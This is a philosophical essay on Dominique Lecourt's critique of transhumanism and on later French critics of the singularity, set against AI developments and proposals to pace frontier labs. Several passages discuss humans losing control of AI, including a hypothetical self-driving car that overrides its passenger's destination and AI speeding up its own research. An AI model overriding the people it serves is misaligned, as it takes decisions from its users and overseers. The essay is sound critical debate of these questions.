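# Dominique Lecourt's "Humain, posthumain" and later French critiques of the singularity

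## What Lecourt argued in 2003

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. A posthuman is a being, biological or artificial, that would come after humans and no longer count as human. In a lecture for the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) applied the word "transhumanism" to any augmentation of the human and reserved "posthumanism" for whatever would follow once augmentation had crossed the limit of humanity. The singularity is the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and humans can no longer foresee or steer change. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took it up in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

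Dominique Lecourt's *Humain, posthumain* appeared in 2003, between those two publications. Lecourt trained in the French philosophy of science of Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem. Bachelard held that modern sciences use their instruments to produce the phenomena they study. Canguilhem, who was also a physician, held that a living being is healthy when it can set itself new norms as its surroundings change. Three later French critics took other approaches to the subject. Besnier published *Demain les posthumains* in 2009. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who researches AI, published *Le mythe de la Singularité* in 2017. The essayist Éric Sadin has written several books against AI and technological solutionism, the habit of treating every human or political difficulty as a problem with a technical fix.

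### The book and its two camps

The first edition, which Open Library lists as *Humain, post-humain* (2003), has 192 pages. Its subtitle is *la technique et la vie* (technique and life), where *technique* covers tools and skills as well as whole technologies. Lecourt wanted to find the real reasons for the West's unease about biotechnologies that he thought science and industry were bound to develop. Radka Fridrichová's Czech review of the 2011 reissue, also titled *Humain, posthumain*, goes through the four chapters and the appendix in order.

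Lecourt begins with the bio-catastrophists (*bio-catastrophistes*), his name for people who say biotechnology will ruin humanity or human nature. Their main examples are cloning and transgenic crops, plants into which engineers have inserted foreign genes. They speak of crimes against humanity and even against the human species. Lecourt treats this language as a serious political force because he thinks radical fear of technology leads directly to violence.

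The second chapter is about the techno-prophets (*techno-prophètes*), who predict that technology will free the mind from the body and open a new age. They too expect the end of humanity as it now exists, but they welcome it as a completion. According to Fridrichová, Lecourt argues that both predictions rest on the same theological way of thinking.

Hervé-Pierre Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, lists the prophets as Kurzweil, Vinge, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the biotechnology executive William Haseltine and the organised transhumanists. All of them worked in the United States. The pessimists, as Lecourt noted, were European, above all the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas.

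Lambert disputes this geography. In Germany itself, Peter Sloterdijk had caused a considerable scandal in 1999 by taking the posthuman seriously in *Règles pour le parc humain*. In France, Jean-Pierre Dupuy was writing pessimistically about nanotechnology the same year Lecourt's book appeared. The Swede Nick Bostrom and the Briton David Pearce had interested Oxford University, home of the Future of Humanity Institute, in a European version of transhumanism.

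Lambert also counts the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama among the prophets, which is odd. Le Dévédec (2017), in *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l'essentialisation de la nature humaine*, treats Fukuyama and the philosopher Leon Kass as two of the major representatives of bioconservatism, the current that opposes the biomedical enhancement of human beings, so America had its pessimists too. Hottois (2010) points out that Fukuyama invokes Orwell and Huxley from the first page of his book on our posthuman future, and a prophet would be unlikely to rely on them. Lambert introduces his list with a conditional (if one had to accept the dichotomy), so the placing may be his own and not Lecourt's.

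The geographical division therefore fails, but Lecourt's main claim does not depend on it. If hope and dread about technology are two versions of one way of thinking, we should expect to find both on either side of the Atlantic, and even in the same person. Lambert describes such a person, though without drawing this conclusion. Jean-Michel Truong, a French novelist and AI specialist, forecast like a techno-prophet that a new form of life, the "Successor", would take over from humans as the home of consciousness. But he told it with a bio-catastrophist's gloom, as a story that ends in the disintegration of humanity.

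AI has a limited place in Lecourt's book, so using his argument against the singularity extends it. Fridrichová describes the techno-prophets as heralding a triumphal entry into a new era through artificial intelligence, and Vinge's name links them to the singularity. But the main examples in the rest of the book are medical and genetic. Three years later, Lecourt still thought biotechnology would change societies more deeply than the information and communication technologies then spreading.

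Lecourt gives his own account of technique in the third chapter and applies it to cloning, eugenics and the idea of the person in the fourth. An appendix discusses Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent homemade bombs to American scientists and engineers between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski tried to build a philosophy of "anti-science" that would protect life from techno-science, and Lecourt places him between the two camps. This makes sense if Kaczynski believed the prophets' predictions about the power of machines and reacted to them as a catastrophist. Fridrichová adds that Kaczynski still had admirers in Europe who would defend his genius.

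In a new prologue to the 2011 reissue, Lecourt recalled that hardly anyone outside the United States knew the words "posthumanism" and "transhumanism" when he wrote the book. He added ecological activism to the threats he saw to humanism, along with the talk of decline that surrounds the "limits of the planet". He also blamed popular culture, arguing that two centuries of stories about mad scientists and sorcerer's apprentices, and lately Hollywood films about murderous biologists, had taught the public to take an interest in science only when it provokes emotion.

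### One mythology with the sign reversed

Lecourt's case against the two camps is easiest to judge when one reads the book together with two shorter texts, a lecture that he gave in Marseille in 2006 and a newspaper article of May 2011. It then comes to this:

1. Both camps take technique to be the application of scientific knowledge.
2. Both credit science, and human beings through science, with total power.
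3. Both tell a story with a final ending, salvation or ruin.
4. Both are therefore theology in secular form.

The first premise comes from the lecture *La technique et la vie*, in which Lecourt (2008) described an almost all-powerful illusion that technique is the application of science already in hand. He traced the illusion back to Descartes and Bacon and thought it gained new authority in the nineteenth century with Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer, whom he called philosopher-engineers. In his account, some people who share the illusion like the results and trust science, while others see biologists interfering with procreation and food, two processes vital to the species, and conclude that science itself is demonic. Lecourt compared the outcome to a witch trial and thought its real target was a caricature of science drawn by science's worshippers.

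Lecourt (2011) addressed the second premise in *Le catastrophisme ambiant nous empêche de préparer l'avenir*, where he compared catastrophism with scientism, the faith that science can answer every question and cure every ill. He argued that believers in scientism worship their own reason, which science has made divine, and that catastrophists also believe in human omnipotence but see it as negative rather than positive. Lecourt called the two "variants of a single mythology" that flatters human narcissism by putting man in the place of God or the Devil.

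Lecourt traces the third premise to Christianity, from which he says the West inherited an idea of time as an arrow, while other civilisations thought in cycles. Enlightenment thinkers turned this idea into a secular philosophy of progress, in which scientific advance would bring material comfort, comfort would remove the causes of conflict, and humanity would improve morally. That philosophy remained influential until after Hiroshima. Since then, more and more people have continued to see time as moving in one direction but expected it to lead to something terrible. Later observers have found much the same pattern among people who are hopeful about the future. Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, describes transhumanism as the contemporary version of the quest for immortality, with the posthuman as its new man.

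The premises fit the techno-prophets rather well but the bio-catastrophists less well. A person can believe that humanity could destroy itself without believing that it is all-powerful, because destruction is easier than mastery. Many fears about technology are about people losing control of what they have made. Not every critic of biotechnology expects humanity's ruin, either. Habermas worried that a person whose genome had been selected by someone else might no longer see herself as the author of her own life and the equal of those who chose. His argument may be unconvincing, but it involves no apocalypse and would apply even if only one child were ever affected.

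### Jonas, fear and precaution

A warning that has the shape of a religious story may still be right. An idea's origin and resemblances explain why people find it gripping, and possibly why they should check it with extra care, but they don't show whether the danger is real. Jonas is the hard case for Lecourt. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", a method of discovering what we value, and what we owe to later generations, by picturing its loss.

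In 2011 Lecourt mentioned Jonas as the advocate of an "ethics of fear". He immediately went on to complain that a metaphysical thesis was being hammered into people as if it were destiny, namely that humanity has acquired, through science, a power that can annihilate it as a species. In the 2006 lecture he had listed the heuristic of fear, without naming Jonas, among the conclusions some people draw once they take scientists for sorcerer's apprentices.

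This argument is too quick, because an ethics of fear differs from a heuristic of fear. Someone can use fear to find out what is at stake and then reason about it coolly. Hottois quotes a passage in which Jonas finds the serious side of science fiction in "well-documented thought experiments" that can serve this purpose. Unlike a prophecy, a documented thought experiment is open to correction. In *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, Gillouard (2020) reads Jonas and Dupuy to ask how catastrophist thinking can move people to keep the Earth habitable. Someone who hopes to prevent the disaster is not announcing a destiny. The thesis that Lecourt calls metaphysical is, at least for nuclear weapons, a claim about arsenals and their effects that physicists and climate scientists can examine.

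Lecourt concedes much of this in his remarks on precaution. The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty about a serious danger is no reason to put off measures against it. In 2006 he accepted it as a possible instrument of sustainable development and objected to people who read it as a rule of abstention or outright prohibition. In 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident, he allowed that the disaster had given new and powerful arguments to those who had turned against the philosophy of progress. He went on to say that no one can prove the absence of risk, and that a "precautionary man" who demanded such proof would have to give up all progress in knowledge and action. But anyone who becomes aware of a potential risk, he argued, can and must try to establish whether it is real and find a way around it.

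Lecourt took his model from Gaston Berger, the French founder of *prospective*, a discipline of preparing for the future. Berger denied that it could ever be a science. Some events can't be foreseen, but people can stay alert to surprises and prepare to avert a danger or seize an opportunity. By that standard, a good warning leads people to investigate and prepare rather than leaving them too afraid to act. Much of Jonas's work could pass this test. That leaves Lecourt's complaint about tone and the politics of fear, which has some force. He worried that governments would give in to religious pressure groups on bioethics, and that an old alliance of theology and politics would return and restrict everyone's liberty.

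### Technique, life and new norms

Lecourt argued that technique came before science and so did not begin as applied science. Humans made tools long before there was any science, and palaeontologists recognise a human site first by its technical objects. In the 2006 lecture, he said that technique began with the cunning and imagination of a living being that faced a nature much stronger than itself. That being used technique to extend its organic force and build its own milieu. Science came late, at first as a detour when technical thinking had run into an obstacle. Galileo's work grew out of the questions of Renaissance engineers who struggled with ballistics and hydraulics, and thermodynamics, a new branch of physics, grew out of Sadi Carnot's study of the efficiency of steam engines.

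Both examples are good, but they establish less than Lecourt needs. Technique came first historically, but today's techniques may not stand in the same relation to science. Gene transfer into crops depends on molecular biology, which Lecourt himself dates from the discovery of the double helix in 1953, and he readily describes technique as "guided by science". He would reply that science also depends on technique. Biology has become what Bachelard called phenomenotechnical, because biologists now produce the phenomena they study, and they owe the speed of the last fifty years largely to computers and to physical and chemical methods. This reply seems fair. It replaces the picture of engineers simply applying scientific knowledge, though a large part of modern technique still depends on prior theory.

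The second half of the alternative concerns human nature. According to Fridrichová, Lecourt says in the book that human nature exists only in the imagination of certain ideologues of the social contract, and that technique plays a full part in making each person an individual. In the lecture he said, more gently, that when people see biotechnology as a threat to human nature, it may really be shaking their *representation* of that nature, which had always depended on the state of technique. That loss is still serious, because the representation supported the ideas of natural law and natural morality and served as an absolute foundation for whole systems of norms. New techniques, such as the wheel or electricity in their day, destroy a familiar world and open one that nobody could predict.

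Lecourt therefore called for normative invention (*invention normative*), the making of new moral and social norms when a technique unsettles the old ones. He compared the philosophical effort this requires to the one the West made in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He defined ethics as the reflection that aims to ground the hierarchy of values humanity accepts at a given moment, and he saw it as a field of conflict because every value opposes another. He considered clinging to established values when the time has come to rebuild the attitude most contrary to human dignity. Besnier and Sadin later gave dignity a more protective sense.

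A transhumanist could agree with much of this, and could ask why humans should stop short of the posthuman if technique is in essence an aim of surpassing limits, as Lecourt says, and human nature is no fixed foundation. Lecourt's answer is that technique belongs to the life of embodied beings and has no final state to reach. He warned against illusions about any coming superhumanity and asked people to reinvent their way of being human. He disagreed with transhumanists more about the story people tell about change than about any particular change. He was permissive about particular changes. According to Fridrichová, he found eugenics acceptable up to a point, as a way for humans to rid themselves of imperfections such as aggression.

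In the lecture, however, Lecourt also blamed scientists for premature announcements about gene therapy and AIDS, and companies for trying to impose genetically modified crops on Europe without explanation. He also blamed the companies for the difficulty poor populations had in getting medicines. He said that applying new knowledge to industry does not automatically make society better off.

Reproductive cloning shows how normative invention would work. In the last chapter, Lecourt holds that if one partner in a couple is sterile, it would not be immoral to clone that partner so that the couple could have a child. A bio-catastrophist would call this a crime against the species because it breaks with sexual procreation. On Lecourt's view this charge is unfounded, since it treats one inherited way of having children as a norm of nature. The child would be a genetic twin of one parent, born a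 generation later, so the law would still have to say who the parents are. The family would have to decide what to tell the child and how to keep a known genome from becoming a set of expectations, a concern close to Habermas's. Whether the procedure would harm the child's health is a separate question, to which the argument about human nature is irrelevant.

Fridrichová regrets that Lecourt calls several times for a change of values and tells us what we ought to do, but never how. She partly excuses him, suggesting that providing a method may not be philosophy's job today and that he may have wanted readers to form their own view. The excuse is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can write rules in advance if a new technique opens an unpredictable world. But readers can still ask for a criterion for telling good new norms from bad ones.

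Lecourt comes closest to offering a criterion late in the last chapter, where he turns to Diderot and to the emotions and freedom of the individual. He writes that the ethical task is to organise our emotions and thoughts so that our capacities to think, act, feel and be moved grow, for ourselves and for others. This criterion would at least rule out cloning a child to order as somebody's replacement. It gives much less help with eugenics against aggression, because people disagree about which capacities such a treatment would enlarge and which it would destroy, and Lecourt doesn't say who should decide.

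Lecourt returned to the subject in a foreword to the Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020). He wrote that ethics cannot be limited to prohibitions and is also meant to explore new ways of being. He also asked what would become of people who dream only of meeting their basic needs, and who could never acquire an implant, a transplant or a copyrighted chromosome. He concluded that everyone is responsible for all this, which leaves Fridrichová's question largely unanswered.

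## Is the singularity a forecast or a religious story?

Lecourt wrote mainly about biotechnology, and he attacked the stories people tell about it more than the predictions in them. Ganascia, a computer scientist, wrote about AI. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he argues that the singularity is a poor forecast, because nothing in the machines gives us reason to expect it, and that it is really a myth. The first claim is easier to check, because AI has changed a great deal since 2017.

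### Chips, intelligence and plausibility

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, described the trend in 1965, and it has lasted for some sixty years. Ganascia objects to extrapolating from it to predict that machines will overtake people. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar objection, that Moore's law is an economic and technical regularity, not a law of nature. It is unclear whether the law still holds, and the heads of Nvidia and Intel have each given the answer that suited the products they had to sell. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an article that builds on Ganascia's book, recall that in 2022 the head of Nvidia declared the law finished and the head of Intel declared it alive a few days later.

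Kurzweil's reply, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains, uses Moore's law as a template but rests on a succession of technologies, each building on the ones before, so the end of one kind of chip need not end the trend. He calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns and traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and tools to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

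This lets Kurzweil answer the objection about chips, but he must then defend a law of cosmic history, which is much harder. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, who reviewed Ganascia's book in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, pointed out that palaeontologists count five or six mass extinctions, which do not fit an exponential curve. Even if Kurzweil is wrong about the extinctions, his forecast for the next twenty years could still be right.

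Leroux and Larivée also see a contradiction in relying on the continuity of Moore's law to predict a sudden break in history. I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because steady growth can carry something across a threshold, as steady heating brings water to the boil. Some people also expect superintelligence without expecting a break. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) divides the singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and describes a physicist, Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

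Ganascia next argues that computing power differs from intelligence. As Leroux and Larivée put it, more power makes data processing more efficient but not more intelligent. They also cite his claim that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes information that people already have. In their example, a program that finds a cancer on an X-ray uses medical knowledge that humans transferred to it.

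A year after the book, Ganascia credited machines with more ability. In an article for The UNESCO Courier (2018), he wrote that they were exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields and that computers were proving mathematical theorems, or helping to prove them. But he held that they had no will of their own, and his argument depends much more on this than on any limit to what machines can do.

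Ganascia also distinguishes the possible from the plausible. A scenario is possible if it contains no contradiction and breaks no known law, but calling it plausible requires some evidence that the world is heading that way. Fiction needs only possibility, and Ganascia has written a novel of this kind under the name Gabriel Naëj. In an interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he described it as the story of a young man whose mother wants to live on after her death as a robot with her downloaded consciousness.

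People who spend public money need to know whether a prediction is plausible. Leroux and Larivée cite Ganascia's example of the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European attempt to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. More than a hundred researchers protested against its governance, aims and cost. The distinction is good, but plausibility depends on the available evidence, so a judgment made in 2017 can go out of date.

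### Which religion?

The second charge is that the singularity is a myth. Ganascia compares it with gnosticism, a group of early religious doctrines in which the created world is badly made and people escape it through knowledge. In this comparison, engineers have the knowledge, and the body is the part of creation to escape. Ben-Ari, however, read the book as comparing the singularity with the monotheistic religions and their belief in a better world. The blurb of *Le mythe de la singularité* refers to a new millenarianism, the expectation of a coming age that will transform everything.

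These comparisons conflict to some extent, because orthodox Christians hold that a good God made a good world, whereas the gnostics thought that an inferior god had made the world badly.

Besnier develops the gnostic comparison more fully. According to La Vie des idées (2018), his *Demain les posthumains* already saw a return of gnostic dualism, the sharp division of spirit from matter. In his 2023 lecture, Besnier described sects of the first two Christian centuries that blamed a clumsy or malicious Demiurge for the state of the world. They hoped knowledge would prepare the way for a good divinity, who would take up the work of Creation again and spare people from being born unfinished, sickly and mortal. Besnier thinks transhumanists want the same release and demand the singularity as salvation.

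He adds that waiting for a mutation is the opposite of working for progress, because such a rupture would end humanity instead of continuing it, as progress does. He therefore denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment.

Besnier had been more careful a few years before. In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (May 2019), he called the gnostic parallel a hypothesis for reading transhumanism, and said that the philosopher Raymond Ruyer and, indirectly, Jonas's early work on gnostic religion had anticipated it. He also traced transhumanism to modern ideals as much as to gnostic ones, but he noted that modern thinkers such as Condorcet kept humanity in continuity with nature, while transhumanists and gnostics wanted to break with it.

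Lecourt and Besnier disagree about progress. Lecourt thinks the prophets continue a Christian idea of time that the Enlightenment had made secular, and he draws a parallel between stories that run towards a final ending. Besnier draws a parallel between attitudes to birth and the body, and he thinks the prophets' attitude breaks with the Enlightenment. Like Besnier, Ganascia compares them to the gnostics, but he does so mainly to criticise a claim about machines, while Besnier is criticising a wish to stop being human.

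Different parts of Kurzweil's thought fit each of the two readings. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he treats the spread of order as the purpose of technological change and calls the singularity our "destiny". This looks much more like Lecourt's secular theology than like gnosticism, which sees the universe as botched. But his hope of leaving the biological body behind is gnostic. A researcher who merely expects machines to become better than people at mathematics fits neither reading.

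The religious reading extends beyond philosophers and critics of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, called his American competitors' fascination with machines that outdo humans "very religious".

The singularity's resemblance to a religious story is a weak reason to think it won't happen, just as such a resemblance was a weak reason to dismiss Jonas's warnings. But we can learn something from it about how people hold a belief. Someone making a forecast should be able to say what would count against it. Leroux and Larivée complain that believers in the singularity offer so many versions and dates that nothing could refute them all.

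That is fair to the movement as a whole but unfair to some of its members. In 2024 Ganascia pointed out that Vinge had predicted the singularity for 2023 and that it hadn't come. If the missed date counts against Vinge, then he made a forecast. Leroux and Larivée note that he also said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. That prediction can still be checked, whereas a claim about "destiny" can't be, because it sets no date.

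*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues for scepticism without using the religious argument. It argues that the singularity's association with transhumanism and life extension has distracted people from the important question of whether machines will be able to improve their own intelligence exponentially fast. It then gives reasons for thinking a singularity improbable, none of which depends on whether people hope for immortality.

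### Four claims under one word

In the 2024 interview Ganascia separated the singularity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the idea that machines could one day emulate all human cognitive functions, and from superintelligence, machine intelligence greater than ours. The word "singularity" itself needs dividing further. It bundles at least four claims:

1. Machines surpass people at intellectual work.
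2. AI speeds up research on AI.
3. Humans lose control of what follows.
4. People upload their minds to machines.

Someone can accept the first and reject the rest, and the evidence for each is different.

On the first point, Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

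The result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Each is a sum of products, and each product takes one number from every row and every column. In the determinant, half of these products carry a minus sign, and cancellation makes a fast method possible. The permanent has only plus signs, and the proofs establish that no such method exists for it, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

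This contradicts Ganascia's claim that machines only process what people already know, because nobody knew the proof before. It may have been implicit in the axioms of mathematics, but so was every theorem a human has proved. Ganascia had already conceded in 2024 that machines can create, citing Alan Turing's remark that even a short program can surprise its author.

His other remarks that year have aged worse. He described language models as modules that select words by probability, and enjoyed watching them fail at logic puzzles. The failures of that year's models turned out to be a poor guide to what such systems could become. He also argued that intelligence cannot be general because it varies from person to person, but variation among people doesn't prevent one machine from combining many of their abilities.

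The argument about chips bears on the second claim. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. An objection that rests on chips alone therefore fails, because better methods could still produce better models even if Moore's law stopped.

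The same evidence also supports Ganascia's distinction between computing power and intelligence, because capability didn't come mostly from raw power. He was right that power isn't enough, but this didn't make the forecast implausible, as he thought, because researchers found what else was needed.

Anthropic's statement about algorithms doesn't settle who finds the better methods. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that labs should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a rule would have little point unless AI played a real part in AI research.

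Ganascia missed the importance of this in 2024. When the interviewer asked whether a machine could reprogram itself, he answered that this was simply the definition of machine learning and nothing new. Programs have long adjusted themselves to data, but an AI that helps design a better AI is different because each improvement can help produce the next. How far this will go is uncertain. Anthropic still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow the loop even if it can't stop progress.

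Ganascia still has the most to say about the third claim. He cites Pascal, who wrote that his calculating machine came nearer to thought than anything animals do, yet did nothing that would let us attribute a will to it. A proof of VP ≠ VNP gives us no reason to attribute a will to a machine either. In the *Courier* article, Ganascia concluded that machines remain subject to the objectives we assign them and pose no existential threat.

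The conclusion goes further than the premise supports, because people can lose control of a system that has no will if they have given it the wrong objective or if it pursues the right one by means they didn't foresee. Ganascia himself imagines a self-driving car that refuses to go to the beach because of the sand and takes its passenger to the cinema instead. He says that such a machine would be a disaster, that fortunately it doesn't exist, and that it is essential that machines always submit to our control. I agree, but we wouldn't have to secure that control if the absence of a will guaranteed obedience.

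Neither the mathematical results nor Anthropic's figures provide evidence about uploading, and Ganascia's scepticism about it stands. The gnostic comparison also fits uploading better than it fits the other claims. The religious reading therefore applies best to the part of the singularity with the least evidence, and least to the parts where the evidence has grown.

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist who publishes in France, takes the opposite view to Ganascia and thinks the singularity has already arrived. His book *L'avènement de la Singularité* appeared in March 2024. In *Xerfi Canal*, Jorion (2025) reminded readers of that date and said everyone was now saying the same. In *La Singularité*, Jorion (2025) offered his own experience as evidence. He had put off developing an idea because he expected the next GPT model to make his effort a waste, and he inferred that human beings are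 "very much out of the race".

Jorion's anecdote is one man's experience, and it supports the first claim at most. He still chose the problem and decided to wait. If the singularity includes the loss of human control, the anecdote doesn't show that it has happened, and people who were asking governments in 2026 to slow AI down evidently thought human control was still possible.

### Firefighters who light fires

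Ganascia calls technology leaders who warn about AI *pompiers pyromanes*, or pyromaniac firefighters, because they are building the danger they warn about. According to Leroux and Larivée, he suggests several motives: an addiction to human excess, publicity for the companies, and political gain. They add that a company risks little by raising the alarm. If the singularity never comes, people will be relieved and the company will keep its reputation for caring, as they think happened with the year-2000 bug. But programmers spent years fixing that bug, and a predicted disaster can fail to happen because people acted on the warning.

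In 2024 Ganascia described the motive as a claim to authority. When Sam Altman of OpenAI says that machines will take over, Ganascia hears an expert telling the public that it knows nothing and should leave everything to him. He was just as wary of Elon Musk, who offers to protect people from AI by putting chips in their heads. Ganascia thinks Musk would then decide what goes into them.

Others in France share this suspicion. La Vie des idées (2025) calls transhumanism Silicon Valley's main ideology and says it serves Californian industry. The AI researcher Laurence Devillers expresses the view in the title of DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

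The image of the pyromaniac firefighter doesn't fit Ganascia's view that machines pose no existential threat, because a pyromaniac firefighter lights real fires. If Ganascia is right, the executives are promoting a false alarm, not creating the danger they warn about. And if the threat is real, their bad character is no reason to ignore it.

An open letter from July 2026 allows a better test of the motives. In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A desire for publicity doesn't explain the letter well, because most of the signatories don't run their employers' marketing and they were asking for the means to slow their own industry.

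The charge fits executives better. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei outlined a law with the waiting period, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. But he opposes a general pause, and his company keeps building the systems he warns about, so Ganascia's description is accurate to that extent.

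Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Some of the plan could have that effect, since a rich laboratory can pay for assessments and outside testing more easily than a new rival can. But a government veto over training, and a delay before the strongest model helps build its successor, would burden the leading laboratories most, including Amodei's, so capture explains those parts poorly unless the final law leaves them out.

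A better test would be whether the companies accept such delays before a law compels them, and whether they support rules that someone else has drafted. Ganascia's advice to watch the owners of the technology is sound either way, because even an executive who sincerely asks for a slowdown has a large say in how fast the whole field moves until someone else creates a way to enforce one.

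## What Besnier and Sadin defend, and against what

Besnier thinks transhumanists want to abolish what makes people human, and Sadin thinks people are already giving up their own judgement and speech. Both objections would stand even if machines did everything their makers promise, whereas Ganascia's case against the singularity gets weaker as machines improve.

### Making people instead of receiving them

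Besnier (2012) asks in the subtitle of *Demain les posthumains*, first published in 2009, whether the future still needs us. He thinks that people who speculate about posthumans, or about a humanity enlarged to include animals, robots and cyborgs, have given up Descartes's hope that science would make humans the masters and owners of nature. They imagine a world of chance and sudden novelty in which human initiative is useless. He responds by sketching what he calls a posthumanist ethics, freed from the myths of classical humanism.

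The label is awkward, because in his 2023 lecture Besnier said that a posthumanist future was "assuredly not" desirable. But he also pointed out that the word has two meanings, a world without humans and a set of values to replace humanism. He could reject the first and still want to revise humanism. Giving up the myth of mastery is also consistent with defending vulnerability, since a being that accepts its limits has no need to own nature. Besnier doesn't make this connection, and he may simply have become more hostile over the years.

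The lecture's main argument is about birth. Besnier thinks technology has replaced the question of what a human being is with the question of what we want to make of it. He takes the point from the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who thought modern people refuse birth because they did not choose it. Anders called one result "Promethean shame", the feeling of being inferior to the quality and power of the things we have made. Unlike manufactured objects, which can be replaced, each person is unique and dies. Anders told of a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit or find a spare man to take his place.

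Besnier finds the same wish in the transhumanist programme of artificial wombs, cloning, gene editing, drugs against suffering and mind uploading. He says that abolishing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death would mean abolishing the human.

That may be true of the list as a whole, but not of each item. Michel Hannoun, a doctor in the audience, mentioned his hip replacement, glasses, implants and stents and said he already felt augmented. Besnier answered that Hannoun was only repaired, because these devices let him go on meeting the norms of the species. Besnier hesitated over the pacemaker, but said that someone with shark genes for sensing electric fields, or bat genes for echolocation, would be augmented.

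In his 2019 article, Besnier also refused to oppose assisted reproduction or to recommend a return to natural birth without ultrasound. He wanted to revive a concern for vulnerability, which he understood as openness to communication, empathy, desire and death. He took his model for this concern from Jonas, who thought we should treat nature as we treat a newborn child, as something fragile and full of promise.

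The norms of the species are a poor foundation for this. Lecourt, following Canguilhem, would say that a healthy being can set itself new norms, so the existing ones can't determine what medicine may do. Vaccines already give people resistance they would not otherwise have. Finitude, the condition of being born, vulnerable and mortal, is a better foundation. A person who gained thirty healthy years would still have come into the world without choosing to, could still fall ill and would still die. Finitude therefore counts against trying to abolish death but hardly against more modest aims, which is consistent with Besnier's tolerance of assisted reproduction.

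### Signs, signals and useless things

Besnier also thinks that digital culture is destroying symbolic life, which he explains by distinguishing signs from signals. A sign invites another sign in return and so begins a dialogue, while a signal, such as a red light, triggers a reaction and leaves no room for negotiation. He holds that chatbots only appear to use signs, because they calculate which word is likely to come next.

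The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who directs the Institut Diderot, had asked ChatGPT for a magazine article about itself and found the result flat but not stupid. He then asked for a love poem to his wife, giving her age and tastes, and thought the poem neither a masterpiece nor absurd. It troubled him that a program with no consciousness could write passable texts.

Besnier replied by explaining the word statistics again, which doesn't resolve the difficulty. How a text was produced doesn't determine whether it invites an answer, and people answer chatbots all the time. His distinction makes more sense as the claim that a sign comes from a sender who means it and whom the reader can hold to it.

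Besnier defines human intelligence as the ability to resist automatisms, beginning with instinct, and adds the ability to do things that serve no purpose, such as poetry. Machines write poems too, so the poem itself can't be the difference. But a person who spends an evening writing a poem, even a bad one, has resisted the urge to click, react and be efficient, so this part of Besnier's case doesn't depend on how clever machines become.

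### Ecologists and transhumanists

Besnier suspects that some ecologists, like the transhumanists, want to be finished with humans. He groups the transhumanists with thinkers such as Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers, who imagine a kind of parliament of humans and non-humans. He says transhumanists mostly find humans feeble, while many ecologists find them harmful.

The journalist and essayist Ariel Kyrou objected that this was a dangerous short cut. Stengers, Donna Haraway and others like them reason about a finite world, while transhumanists want to abolish limits. They also want to merge only with human-made machines, so they never really leave the human behind. The ecologists want to return to the body and to matter, including animals, plants and minerals.

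Besnier agreed that it would be a mistake to confuse ecologists with transhumanists, and that ecologists, unlike transhumanists, value the body. He had paired them because both want to end the human as it has existed so far. As evidence of kinship, he cited the extropians, transhumanists of the 1990s led by Max More, who hoped to resist entropy through technology. Besnier associated them with schemes to reflect sunlight with small mirrors or move the Earth away from the Sun. Kyrou replied that many of the people he had named oppose geoengineering.

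Kyrou's argument is the stronger one here. The extropians show that some transhumanists take an interest in ecological problems, but not that ecologists share transhumanist aims, since someone can want rivers and forests to count in political decisions without asking for people to disappear.

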